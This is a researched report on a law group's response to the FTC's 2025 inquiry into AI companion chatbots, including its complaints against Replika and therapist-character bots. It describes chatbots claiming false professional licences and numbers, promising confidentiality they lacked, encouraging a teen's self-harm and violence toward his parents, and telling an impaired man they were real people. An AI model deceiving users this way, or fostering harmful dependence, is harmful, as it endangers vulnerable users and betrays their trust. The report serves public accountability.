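# Meetali Jain's response to the FTC's 2025 inquiry into AI companion chatbots

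## The FTC inquiry and the organisation that responded to it

On September 11, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, announced an inquiry into companion chatbots, which are chatbots that companies design, or people use, as a friend, partner or confidant. It ordered seven companies to explain how they test these products and what they do to limit harm to children and teenagers. The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), a US litigation and advocacy organisation directed by the lawyer Meetali Jain, was one of the groups that responded publicly. By then, TJLP was suing two of the seven companies, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, on behalf of parents whose children had died.

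The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP, 2025) supported the inquiry, calling the FTC's decision "a welcome step", but its brief statement did not list things for the agency to look into. TJLP made specific requests in two complaints that it and partner organisations sent to the FTC in January and June 2025. Both complaints predate the inquiry, but they are the best evidence of what TJLP wanted the agency to examine.

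### What a 6(b) order is

The FTC made its demands under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, so lawyers call them 6(b) orders. The section lets the commissioners, who head the agency and decide by vote, require a company to file a special report or answer specific questions in writing about its business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC (2025) explained in an overview of its powers, revised in July 2025, that a company that objects may petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the order. If a company fails to comply, the FTC can send it a notice of default and sue in federal court, and after a 30-day grace period the company owes a penalty for each further day.

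All of this can happen to a company that the FTC does not suspect of wrongdoing. The agency may use Section 6(b) for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and it described the chatbot inquiry in those terms when it announced the orders. Such studies can lead to public reports, such as the one FTC staff published in January 2025 on the partnerships and investments that link the largest cloud providers, including Alphabet and Amazon, to AI developers (FTC, 2025). A report may influence legislators or later cases, but it carries no fine and does not require a company to change a product.

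An enforcement case can do both, but it needs a firmer basis. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers could be deceptive if the company's own tests indicated otherwise. A feature that injured children who had no reasonable way to protect themselves could be unfair, whatever the company had advertised.

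Before it brings such a case, the Commission must have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law. It can then issue a complaint setting out the charges. The company may settle or contest the charges before an administrative law judge, with an appeal to the full Commission and then to a federal court of appeals. The Commission can also seek an injunction directly from a federal district court.

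Snap, one of the seven companies, had already reached the first stage of this process. In January 2025, eight months before the 6(b) orders, the FTC referred a complaint to the Department of Justice about My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app. According to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025), the agency said its investigation had given it reason to believe that Snap was violating the law or was about to. The FTC said nothing similar about any company when it announced the chatbot study.

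TJLP's two complaints were requests for the FTC to investigate companies, unlike the complaints the Commission itself issues to bring charges. Such a request does not start a court case, and the agency need not act on it. Encode, a youth advocacy group that filed the January complaint with TJLP and the Young People's Alliance, said that they had submitted it under 16 CFR 2.2, the FTC's rule for these requests. That complaint was against Luka, which makes the companion app Replika and did not receive a 6(b) order. The June complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), had 22 signatories, including TJLP. Groups that file these requests may never learn the outcome, because the FTC keeps its investigations non-public and does not discuss complaints about specific companies.

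### The seven companies and the FTC's questions

The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Chairman Andrew Ferguson later told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the agency had picked the firms "very selectively" so that the study would not drag on. Their products vary: Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app built around conversations with invented characters, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that some people also confide in.

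Both fall within the inquiry because the FTC defined its subject broadly. In the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the template for all seven orders, an "AI companion product or service" is any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. The definition applies however the company markets the program. This breadth matters for TJLP because its case against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT, which a study limited to apps sold as companions would not cover. Instagram probably appears beside its parent, Meta, because the FTC told recipients not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries.

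Each company had 45 days from receipt to file its special report, which put the nominal deadline in late October 2025. In a cover letter, the Commission's secretary asked for a call by September 25 to settle timing and format (Tabor, 2025). A company official had to swear to the report, and federal law penalizes false reports. Because the FTC also invited recipients to propose narrower versions of its questions, the final scope may differ from the published template and from company to company.

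The template has 23 numbered items, many with long lists of sub-questions. Most cover the period from January 1, 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several have no time limit.

Many of the FTC's questions concern money and attention. The FTC asked each company how it earns revenue from its chatbots and whether it had linked that revenue to measures of how much people use them. It asked for monthly revenue and profit for each product, with revenue split by age group. It also asked for any plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including investor presentations. Companies had to report how many minutes a day people spend with the chatbot, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The higher percentiles reveal heavy use, which an average can hide. The FTC defined children as under 13, teens as 13 to 17, and young adults as 18 to 24.

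Companies also had to list the 100 most popular characters for each age group, explain how they decide which to offer or withdraw, and describe any design choices they had made to compete with other providers. The FTC asked separately about characters that present themselves as licensed professionals, the problem at the centre of the June complaint. It also asked how companies had decided what to allow in sexually themed conversations, how they had trained their chatbots accordingly, and how common such output was among minors.

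The FTC's safety questions covered the periods before and after a product's release. For the period before release, the FTC asked what harms the company had chosen to look for, what thresholds a version had to meet, and the job title of the person who approved its release. It also asked for every protective measure the company had considered and the reasons for each rejection. It repeated much of this for the period after release and added questions about how the company detects harm. The term "negative impact", used throughout these questions, covers any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's output, use (including excessive use), design elements or software architecture.

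On age limits, the FTC asked how companies check or estimate a user's age, which methods they had considered and rejected, and what happens when a user's message suggests the user is a child. It asked what companies tell users and parents about features, risks and the intended audience. It also asked what personal information companies draw from conversations, what they infer from it, how long they keep it, and who buys or receives it.

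The most pointed request concerns complaints. The FTC demanded complaints from users, with identifying details removed, and all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised over negative impacts, parental controls or the handling of personal data. It also demanded the company's analysis and any response the company considered. The request would cover an email in which an engineer warned a manager that a chatbot was unsafe for teenagers.

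None of this is evidence that such an email exists. The template shows what FTC staff wanted to know in September 2025 and contains no findings about what any company did. Many items include the words "if applicable", and the template has a blank for the company's name, so a question about rejected safety measures does not imply that a particular company had rejected one. The public may see only part of the companies' answers. The FTC committed to reporting confidential commercial information in aggregate or anonymous form, and to giving a company ten days' notice, with some statutory exceptions, before disclosing a submission the company had marked confidential. The eventual report, which Ferguson expects to release in 2027, could describe a practice in detail without saying which of the seven companies engaged in it.

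### Why the commissioners wanted the study

The Commission voted 3-0 to issue the orders. In the press release, Ferguson said that protecting children online was "a top priority" for the agency, and that innovation was too. He said it was important to consider the effects of chatbots on children while keeping the United States a global leader in the industry. He said the study would help the FTC understand how AI firms develop their products and what they do to protect children, and he did not accuse the firms of anything.

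The commissioners struck the same balance in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which authorised the orders on September 10. They wrote that AI needs room to innovate, and that their interest in protecting consumers is greatest when those consumers are vulnerable, as children and the elderly are. They were concerned that chatbots might instruct children in violent or physically harmful acts or draw them into obscene role-play, and that children might tell a trusted "friend" things that a company could sell or exploit. They relied on "media reports" for the suggestion that some companies had released companion chatbots without adequate evaluation or monitoring.

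Commissioner Melissa Holyoak gave a more specific reason. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) cites reports in the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* that employees might have warned their companies about deploying companion chatbots without doing enough to protect young users. That concern very likely explains the demand for documents about employees' warnings. Holyoak had also been asking for such a study for months, and pointed to speeches she gave in April and June 2025.

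Neither Holyoak nor the resolution mentions the complaints that TJLP had joined. The complaints may still have influenced the inquiry, since FTC staff could have read them and the agency does not discuss such filings. But Holyoak's first cited speech came after the January complaint and before the June one, and both she and the resolution attributed their concerns about chatbots to press reports. The published papers contain no evidence that the two complaints prompted the inquiry.

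The commissioners left room for the study to lead to enforcement. They authorised "any and all compulsory process" and cited, among other powers, Section 20 of the FTC Act, which provides for the demands that staff use to investigate suspected unfair or deceptive practices. Holyoak wrote that Section 6(b) helps inform the Commission's enforcement and policy work. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) went further and raised the possibility of later law enforcement inquiries. Its sources included the complaint in a lawsuit against OpenAI that TJLP had helped to file.

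### Meetali Jain and the Tech Justice Law Project

Jain founded TJLP in 2023. According to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, she began her career representing people detained after the September 11 attacks, including at Guantanamo Bay, and later litigated human rights and immigration cases and taught in law clinics in the United States and South Africa. She began working on disinformation and other harms from technology in 2017 at the campaign group Avaaz, and worked on US technology law and policy at Reset Tech from 2021. TJLP, which now calls itself Tech Justice Law, brings lawsuits, petitions regulators and helps other lawyers do the same. It built a public tracker of technology litigation with the Knight-Georgetown Institute and a Georgetown University programme. It is best known for the suit it filed with the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2024 for Megan Garcia, whose son had used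 Character.AI before his death. In August 2025, about two weeks before the FTC's announcement, it helped file a case against OpenAI over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

This work rests on the premise, stated in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*, that conduct that would be illegal or dangerous in a person should not gain immunity because software carries it out. In court, TJLP relies heavily on product liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. A design defect is a flaw in how a company designed a product, rather than a fault in one copy. If a chatbot's design leads it to encourage a suicidal teenager to keep talking, a lawyer can argue that the defect lies in the product rather than in a single conversation. The FTC's definition of negative impact also covers design elements and software architecture, so the agency and TJLP's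 lawyers are looking for some of the same facts under different laws.

Plaintiffs and the FTC obtain those facts differently. A plaintiff whose case gets far enough can use discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. The plaintiff's lawyers can then use that material against the company they are suing. The special reports go to the FTC, and the orders don't give outside litigants access to them.

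## What TJLP and Jain said in public

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) responded publicly to the inquiry on September 23, 2025, twelve days after the FTC announced it. TJLP issued the statement in its own name and quoted no staff. Jain may have written or approved the text, but she does not appear to have commented on the inquiry under her own name. The closest she came was a signed statement about Character.AI on October 29, in which she called for more action from regulators but did not mention the FTC.

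### The claims in TJLP's statement

In its two-paragraph September statement, TJLP welcomed the inquiry and claimed that companies had rushed chatbots to market without adequate safety testing and designed them to exploit vulnerabilities by mimicking human interaction, and that some children had died as a result. TJLP presented all of these claims as fact, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

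The FTC had set out to learn, among other things, whether the testing was adequate. It said in its announcement that it wanted to know what steps, "if any", companies had taken to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. It had not published its findings by June 2026, when MLex described the study as forthcoming.

Some of the public evidence came from people suing the companies. Adam Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 16 that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model his son used, into one week to beat competitors (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). If he is right, TJLP's claim holds for that one model.

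Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, gave the same subcommittee results from independent tests of Meta AI. Researchers used accounts that posed as teenagers and wrote messages with obvious references to suicide. Meta AI responded with appropriate help in only about one in five of those conversations. This is good evidence that the product was unsafe when Common Sense Media tested it, but it doesn't show whether Meta failed to look for the problem before release or found it and released the chatbot anyway. Meta's answers to the FTC's questions about release thresholds and rejected safety measures could show which happened.

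The FTC agreed with much of what TJLP said about imitation. It wrote that chatbots "can effectively mimic human characteristics, emotions, and intentions" and that their friend-like design may lead some users, especially children and teens, to trust them. It did not say that companies were exploiting anyone. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association described to the senators how exploitation could work. He said that puberty makes adolescents unusually sensitive to social feedback before they are able to stop themselves from staying online too long, and that chatbots agree with users about almost everything. A product could take advantage of these weaknesses even if nobody at the company planned to. Prinstein also said that the technology is so new that researchers urgently need to study its long-term effects.

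TJLP's gravest claim was that some children "have paid the price with their lives". It was also representing the parents of two of those children, and the cause of the deaths is disputed in court. When the FTC opened the study, Meador used the word "allegedly" in describing the chatbot's part in Adam Raine's death. The families' chat logs may show what the chatbots wrote, but a court would still have to decide whether that caused the deaths.

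TJLP welcomed the inquiry as a step towards making the industry prioritise safety, but it did not ask the FTC to add a company or a question, publish its results by a certain date, or follow the study with an enforcement case. It also did not mention its two earlier complaints to the agency.

### How other groups and the companies responded

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded on the day of the announcement with *FTC’s AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*. In it, the group's technology advocate J.B. Branch made some of the same accusations as TJLP, saying that companies had treated children as test subjects for AI companions that mimic human emotions and encourage dependency. He wanted the inquiry to lead to enforceable rules from Congress, and said that "voluntary promises are not enough". He also urged lawmakers to reject the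 SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senator Ted Cruz that he said would give AI companies sweeping exemptions from consumer protection laws.

TJLP's statement contained no such demand, although its clients had asked Congress for legislation a week earlier.

In October, California's two Democratic senators sent the FTC more detailed requests. Schiff and Padilla (2025) asked it to examine how engagement-driven algorithms and other design choices might prolong children's exposure to dangerous content. They also wanted the companies to provide aggregated data on heavy users, especially teenagers, whom their systems had flagged for self-harm and who then abruptly stopped using the service. They were presumably looking for deaths or other crises that nobody had connected to a chatbot. Some of those users will have just deleted the app, so the figure would only be a starting point for further questions. The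 senators also called for clear consequences for companies that fail to protect minors, which would take an enforcement case or a new law.

Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* that Meta declined to comment and that Alphabet, OpenAI and X.AI did not immediately respond. Character.AI said it looked forward to "collaborating with the FTC on this inquiry" and had invested heavily in safety, especially for a startup. It said that in the past year it had introduced a separate experience for under-18s and a feature called Parental Insights. It also pointed to disclaimers in every chat telling users that a character is not a real person.

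Character.AI replied by listing features it had added during the past year. This does not settle TJLP's complaint about testing, which was that companies had released chatbots to children before taking such precautions. The disclaimers are more relevant to the complaint about imitation, but they may not work, since a teenager can read that a character is fictional and still become attached to it.

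Snap said that My AI was "transparent and clear about its capabilities and limitations" and that the company looked forward to working with the FTC on policy that "bolsters U.S. innovation while protecting our community". Snap did not mention the complaint about My AI that the FTC had already referred to the Department of Justice.

### The Senate testimony of TJLP's clients

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held its hearing on September 16, five days after the FTC's announcement. Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe, both TJLP clients who were suing Character.AI, testified under oath. Both addressed their opening statements to Congress, and neither mentioned the FTC.

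Garcia said that her son Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, had spent his last months with chatbots that Character Technologies had designed to seem human, gain his trust and keep him engaged. Some had posed as romantic partners and others as licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was an AI or that he should talk to a person, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. Her lawyers had read his last messages, she said, but she had not been allowed to because the company claimed them as confidential trade secrets.

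Doe said that her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months he had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. She later found conversations in which chatbots encouraged the self-harm, blamed his parents for it, and told him that killing them would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment centre at the time of the hearing. The family had already used parental controls and time limits, and he had no social media accounts.

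She also testified that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration, a private alternative to court, by arguing that her son had accepted a contract at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. When the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, asked whether the company had "offered" her that sum, she said yes, but her opening statement described only a cap on liability, not an offer of payment. Belanger (2025) treated the claim as an allegation in *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*.

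Both mothers could describe firsthand how their sons changed, and Doe could describe the messages she found, but they were less able to say what happened inside the company. Garcia told the senators that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". Internal documents could confirm or refute that claim, and the FTC had asked for documents of that kind.

Doe's requests were more specific than anything in TJLP's statement. She asked for comprehensive legislation on children's online safety, for safety testing and third-party certification of AI products before release, and for families to keep the right to sue in open court. Garcia compared chatbots to tobacco, unsafe toys and cars without seat belts, and urged Congress to act quickly.

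TJLP seems to have drawn on this testimony in its statement a week later. Garcia said that the companies had treated her son's life as "collateral damage", and TJLP used the phrase in quotation marks. Doe said that "our children are not experiments", and TJLP accused companies of running experiments with new technologies.

The hearing also led to a second set of demands for information. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap asking for all communications about their chatbot policies, according to his *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The FTC had sent orders to these companies or their parents. Hawley later championed the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. A Senate committee passed it unanimously, and Fox News attributed the vote to the families' testimony.

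### Jain on Character.AI's age limit

On October 29, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. The company was also introducing age checks, and planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with its characters instead. Minors made up about 10 percent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

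Character.AI attributed the decision partly to "questions from regulators" about what teenagers may encounter and how open-ended chat might affect them. The FTC was one of those regulators, and its nominal deadline for answers fell at about the same time. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had also sent the company a formal notice, and it lists the restriction among the changes that companies made or planned after receiving one. When TJLP described what had come before the decision, it named its own lawsuit, investigations by state attorneys general and newer cases by other families, but did not mention either agency. All of these could have contributed, and the company's explanation does not show how much the FTC's order mattered.

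In the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction*, Jain welcomed the change as "a good first step" that the company should have taken before it launched the product. She also called it a classic industry tactic, in which a company launches globally, harms young people and then makes minimal changes. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center works with TJLP on the Character.AI cases, was much warmer. He told Bloomberg Government (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way.

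Jain described the change as raising the minimum age to 18, which overstates it, because teenagers lost open-ended chat but could keep using other parts of the app. In the Bloomberg interview, she noted that the company had not explained what its other planned entertainment for minors would involve.

Jain first objected that Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages to enforce the ban, or how it would protect users' privacy while doing so. The two problems are linked, because a reliable check may require an identity document or a face scan, and a less intrusive one may be easier to evade. Garcia similarly called the company's solution "meaningless without transparency" about how it would verify ages.

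Jain also warned that suddenly cutting off access could harm young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. The company's reduction of chat time over four weeks partly addresses this concern, but it would help a teenager less if they regarded a character as a close friend and were going to lose it on a fixed date.

Her last objection would apply even if the age checks worked perfectly. She said the features that create emotional dependence would remain, and that they also affect people over 18. She told Bloomberg that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", that the cases about minors had revealed only "the tip of the iceberg", and that the next wave of lawsuits would probably concern adults.

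The inquiry focuses on minors, though the FTC will also receive some information about adults. A company could satisfy much of the FTC's stated concern by keeping minors out, but Jain objects that the product would still be harmful to adults.

In February 2026, two senators urged the FTC to examine the effects of AI companions on another group of adults, older people at risk (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026). They described a man named Wongbandue, whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him in their last messages that he was speaking to a real person, and gave him a false address where they could meet. His case supports Jain's argument that an age limit leaves some vulnerable users unprotected. Jain had asked for "more action from lawmakers, regulators, and regular people", but did not say which regulators she meant or what they should do.

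## What TJLP had asked the FTC to investigate

Jain's October 2025 call for regulators to act was vague, but two complaints that TJLP had joined earlier that year named companies, practices and laws. In January, TJLP and two partners accused Luka of deceptive advertising and design in its companion app, Replika. The second complaint, in June, concerned characters that posed as licensed therapists on Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making custom chatbots.

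### The complaint against Replika

Replika, which dates from 2017 and has millions of users, was one of the first major AI products to offer companionship. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped it would give lonely people a friend who was always there, and the company later added romantic conversations (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*).

TJLP, the Young People's Alliance and Encode filed their complaint on January 28, 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, they alleged that Luka's advertisements promised vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits that nobody had clinically validated. They also alleged that some advertisements misstated scientific research or made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. Others, they said, carried testimonials from users who did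 not exist, and displayed real people's details, such as social media handles, to make the testimonials look genuine.

The FTC could check these allegations fairly easily, for example by comparing an advertisement with the research it cites or asking Luka to identify the person behind a testimonial. The legal test for deception does not require proof that anyone was harmed.

The groups' other main allegation was that Replika's human-like design makes users emotionally dependent on it. The chatbots have invented backstories and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. The groups also objected to how Luka sells upgrades. A chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who clicks on it gets a prompt to buy the premium version. The groups alleged that other upgrade messages arrive during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

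TJLP called this design deceptive, but that may be hard to prove, since most users presumably know that Replika is software and can become attached to it anyway. The FTC's unfairness standard might fit better, though the agency would need evidence of injury. The research Chow describes is mixed. One 2023 study found that Replika's chatbots tried to speed up relationships by giving "presents" and raising the subject of confessing love, and that users grew attached in as little as two weeks. Other research linked companion apps to greater social anxiety offline, but studies also found the apps could support people.

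The allegation about dependence also reached the FTC at an awkward time, because Ferguson had just become chairman. In September 2024 he had argued against considering the emotional harm of targeted advertisements when regulating them, writing that regulators should avoid creating categories of "permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He still voted for the companion chatbot study a year later, and the FTC included excessive use among the negative impacts it asked about, though asking companies about dependence commits the agency to much less than suing one over it.

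Replika is officially for adults, but TJLP alleged that it remained popular with teenagers despite its age check and that several of the advertisements addressed teenagers directly. If the advertisements did, Luka was seeking customers its own rules excluded, which would be more serious than some teenagers lying about their age.

In its announcement, TJLP asked only for an investigation. Encode used a social media post to call on the FTC to review the complaint, investigate thoroughly and take "appropriate enforcement action". It wanted the result to protect users of other companion services too. Neither group named a specific penalty or design change when it announced the filing. Sam Hiner, director of the Young People's Alliance, hoped the complaint would prompt the government to rein in these companies. His group also wanted Congress to pass new laws.

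Jain seems to have had a supporting role in the complaint. In a post that appeared with Encode's, a member of the Young People's Alliance credited Noah Coffman with mastering the research and the "FTC legalese", and thanked Jain and another lawyer for their "continuous support and wisdom". TJLP's announcement quoted its policy counsel, Melodi Dinçer, who said technology companies could not solve youth loneliness with "data-extracting and profit-seeking products".

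### The complaint about therapist characters

The June complaint went to the FTC and to the attorney general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington DC. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, led the effort, and its director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, signed the complaint. TJLP was one of many organisations that joined, so this complaint is weaker evidence of TJLP's own priorities than the one it filed with two partners. The document is dated June 10, but the coalition filed it on June 12, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025).

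On both platforms, a user can create a character by supplying a name, a short description and a greeting. The company's language model then writes nearly everything the character says. In *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project called such products "statistics-based word calculators" that the companies offered to users as if they were licensed professionals.

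The signatories alleged four violations: false claims of professional licences, false promises of confidentiality, breaches of the companies' own terms, and inadequate warnings to users.

They tested the most popular therapy character on each platform to see whether it would falsely claim to be licensed. Character.AI's "Therapist" said it held two counselling credentials, then refused to give a licence number, saying its ethics code forbade it. Meta's "therapyy" gave licence details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and soon afterwards for 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" to verify them, but the page did not exist.

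Both characters promised confidentiality. "Therapist" said the only exception was a subpoena or similar legal demand, while "therapyy" said that US health privacy law protected the conversation and that nobody else would ever see it. The companies' privacy policies contradicted both promises. Character.AI reserved the right to use conversations for training and marketing, and Meta's policy let it use collected information for advertising and share it with third parties. Users who believed these promises might tell the chatbot things they would never knowingly give to an advertiser.

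The allegation about terms of use is less straightforward. Character.AI told users not to submit content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice", and Meta told them not to solicit professional advice from its AIs. Because these rules apply to users, a company could answer that its users had broken them. The signatories argued that the companies knew therapist characters were popular, promoted them anyway, and so misled the public about what their platforms allowed. That argument depends partly on what the companies knew, which outsiders cannot see.

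Both companies displayed warnings. Character.AI warned that "Therapist" was not a real person or licensed professional, but in smaller text than the character's claim to be licensed, and the testers saw the warning only during the first few exchanges. Meta's warning also disappeared as messages filled the screen. After the testers stopped using Character.AI, the company emailed them about ten therapist characters, with previews of messages from the chatbots and no warning. The emails were still arriving 18 days later.

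The signatories asked the authorities to investigate both companies and hold them accountable. They proposed that Character.AI bar users from creating characters presented as licensed mental health providers, and preferably also doctors and lawyers. They pointed out that it already blocked some characters, such as Superman and Adolf Hitler. They also noted that when they tried ChatGPT, it did not claim to have a psychiatric licence or promise confidentiality. Two months later, TJLP helped sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, but on different grounds.

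### Testing a character described as unlicensed

In one test, the signatories created a Character.AI character called "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester told the chatbot that they needed help and were glad it was a licensed therapist, then asked for its licence numbers and states. The chatbot said it was licensed in North Carolina and was working on a licence in Florida. When the tester asked for the North Carolina number, it gave 5255 and named the state's social work board as the issuer. The testers searched for the number with the board's online tool and found nobody with that number under any of the board's certifications.

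404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* described this test as run on Meta's platform, but the Consumer Federation of America and its co-signatories listed it among their Character.AI tests.

The test matters because of Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. When a character's name includes "licensed CBT therapist", a company can argue that the user who created the character made the false claim. In this test, the creator had written the opposite, and the company's model supplied the licence, the state and the number. The signatories argued that Section 230 should not protect a company from liability for content that no human user wrote.

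The tester's question assumed that the character was licensed, and chatbots often go along with what a user says. A neutral question might have produced a more accurate answer, but this is a weak defence for Character.AI because a distressed person might well make the same assumption about a character called "Trauma therapist".

A few conversations can prove that a chatbot can make a false claim, but not how often it does. The signatories gave usage figures that suggest how much the problem could matter. Character.AI listed 46 million interactions for "Therapist", over 800,000 for "Trauma therapist" and over 33,000 for "Zoey", and the testers found about 60 more therapy characters. The two largest on Meta's platform had 2 million and 1.3 million. These figures are not numbers of users. 404 Media described the 46 million as messages exchanged, in which case one regular user could account for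 thousands. They also don't show how many users asked about a licence or believed the answer.

The tests also involved no patients, so they cannot show that anyone was harmed. For evidence of harm, the signatories relied on lawsuits against Character.AI and on a study by Moore, Grabb and colleagues, who found that language models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some critical conditions. The study makes harm more plausible, but it did not measure how the models' responses affected the people who read them either.

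### How the complaints compare with the FTC's orders

The FTC asked the seven companies about most of the practices in the two complaints. In the table, a dash means the subject was not among the groups' main allegations.

| Subject | Replika complaint | Therapist complaint | FTC orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and other claims | Unproven benefits, misstated research, fake testimonials | False licences | Claims about uses, features and reliability, including those about characters presented as licensed professionals |
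| Disclosures | Design that blurs the line between software and person | Small warnings that soon disappear | Placement, prominence and timing of disclosures |
| Character approval and company rules | – | Popular characters that break the companies' terms | How companies approve characters and enforce their rules |
| Data use | Exploitation of users' personal data, in Encode's words to the press | False promises of confidentiality | What companies collect, infer, keep and share |
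| Keeping users engaged | Emotional dependence, upgrade prompts at charged moments | Emails from therapist characters | Plans for longer or more frequent chats, and links between engagement and revenue |
| Age limits | Teenagers on an app for adults, advertisements addressed to them | – | Age checks that companies use or have rejected |
| Sexual or romantic content | Blurred images that sell upgrades | – | Decisions to allow it, and how common it is among minors |
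| Safety testing and employees' warnings | – | – | Tests before and after release, and documents about employees' concerns |
| State licensing law | – | Unlicensed practice of medicine | – |

Parts of the FTC's inquiry closely match what TJLP had asked it to investigate. The testers had complained that warnings vanished after a few messages, and the FTC asked when and how prominently companies show these warnings. The FTC also defined a chatbot's "output" to include messages sent outside the platform to bring a user back, which would cover the emails from therapist characters.

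The orders could also fill the largest gap in the June complaint about therapist chatbots. The FTC demanded a representative sample of outputs on each of its advertising and disclosure topics, one of which is characters presented as licensed professionals. If Character.AI and Meta complied in full, the agency would have a much better idea of how common false licence claims are. The FTC also asked each company for every output it had linked to a negative impact and how it had responded, which could reveal whether the companies knew about the problem. Many of the questions cover users of all ages, as the complaint did.

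The FTC mainly added a demand for internal records. TJLP and its partners could test a chatbot or collect advertisements, but they could not see which safety measures a company had rejected or what its employees had warned about.

The clearest omission is Luka. The FTC asked seven other companies how they advertise their chatbots and keep people using them, but it did not ask Luka about its testimonials or blurred images. It has not explained why. It may have considered Replika less important than the others, or preferred to deal with Luka separately. The orders also do not cover whether a therapist character breaks state licensing law, which is a matter for the states.

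The FTC could have learned of the same practices elsewhere, so the overlap does not prove that either complaint influenced the questions. Futurism reported that the American Psychological Association had also written to the agency about Character.AI chatbots that posed as psychologists. 404 Media had published an investigation of Meta's therapist characters in April, and four senators wrote to Meta about them in the week of the June complaint. Meador cited an August Reuters article whose headline said that Meta's rules had let its chatbots give false medical information. Even the question about licensed professionals, the closest match to the complaint, could have come from any of these sources.

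### Replies from the companies and the FTC

Luka did not respond to *Time*'s requests for comment on the January complaint. In 2024, Kuyda responded to some earlier criticism by telling the *Washington Post* that a company cannot account for everything people say in chats and that the technology had improved greatly. Her response might explain an occasional harmful reply, but it does not explain a fake testimonial in an advertisement.

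Meta had already changed its chatbots by the time the June complaint became public. When a user mentioned a "licensed therapist", the chatbots replied with a script saying they were not licensed. 404 Media found that even characters unrelated to therapy did this. The script would address the most obvious false claim, that a chatbot was licensed, but it would not by itself stop a chatbot from promising confidentiality.

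Character.AI answered the psychologists' letter by pointing to its disclaimers, as it did when the FTC announced the inquiry. Therapist characters remained on its platform, and the Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, another consumer group, tested five of them for a report published in January 2026. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026).

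The concern about confidentiality may also have become more pressing. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on his blog about chatbot failures, Brinsa cites a bankruptcy filing and reports a $10 million offer for assets including Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. He says the deal depends on transferring the chat histories without asking users again. If he is right, another company could acquire conversations that a chatbot had told users were private.

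No FTC action on either complaint appears to have become public by December 2026. The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but neither company was a target of the two complaints.

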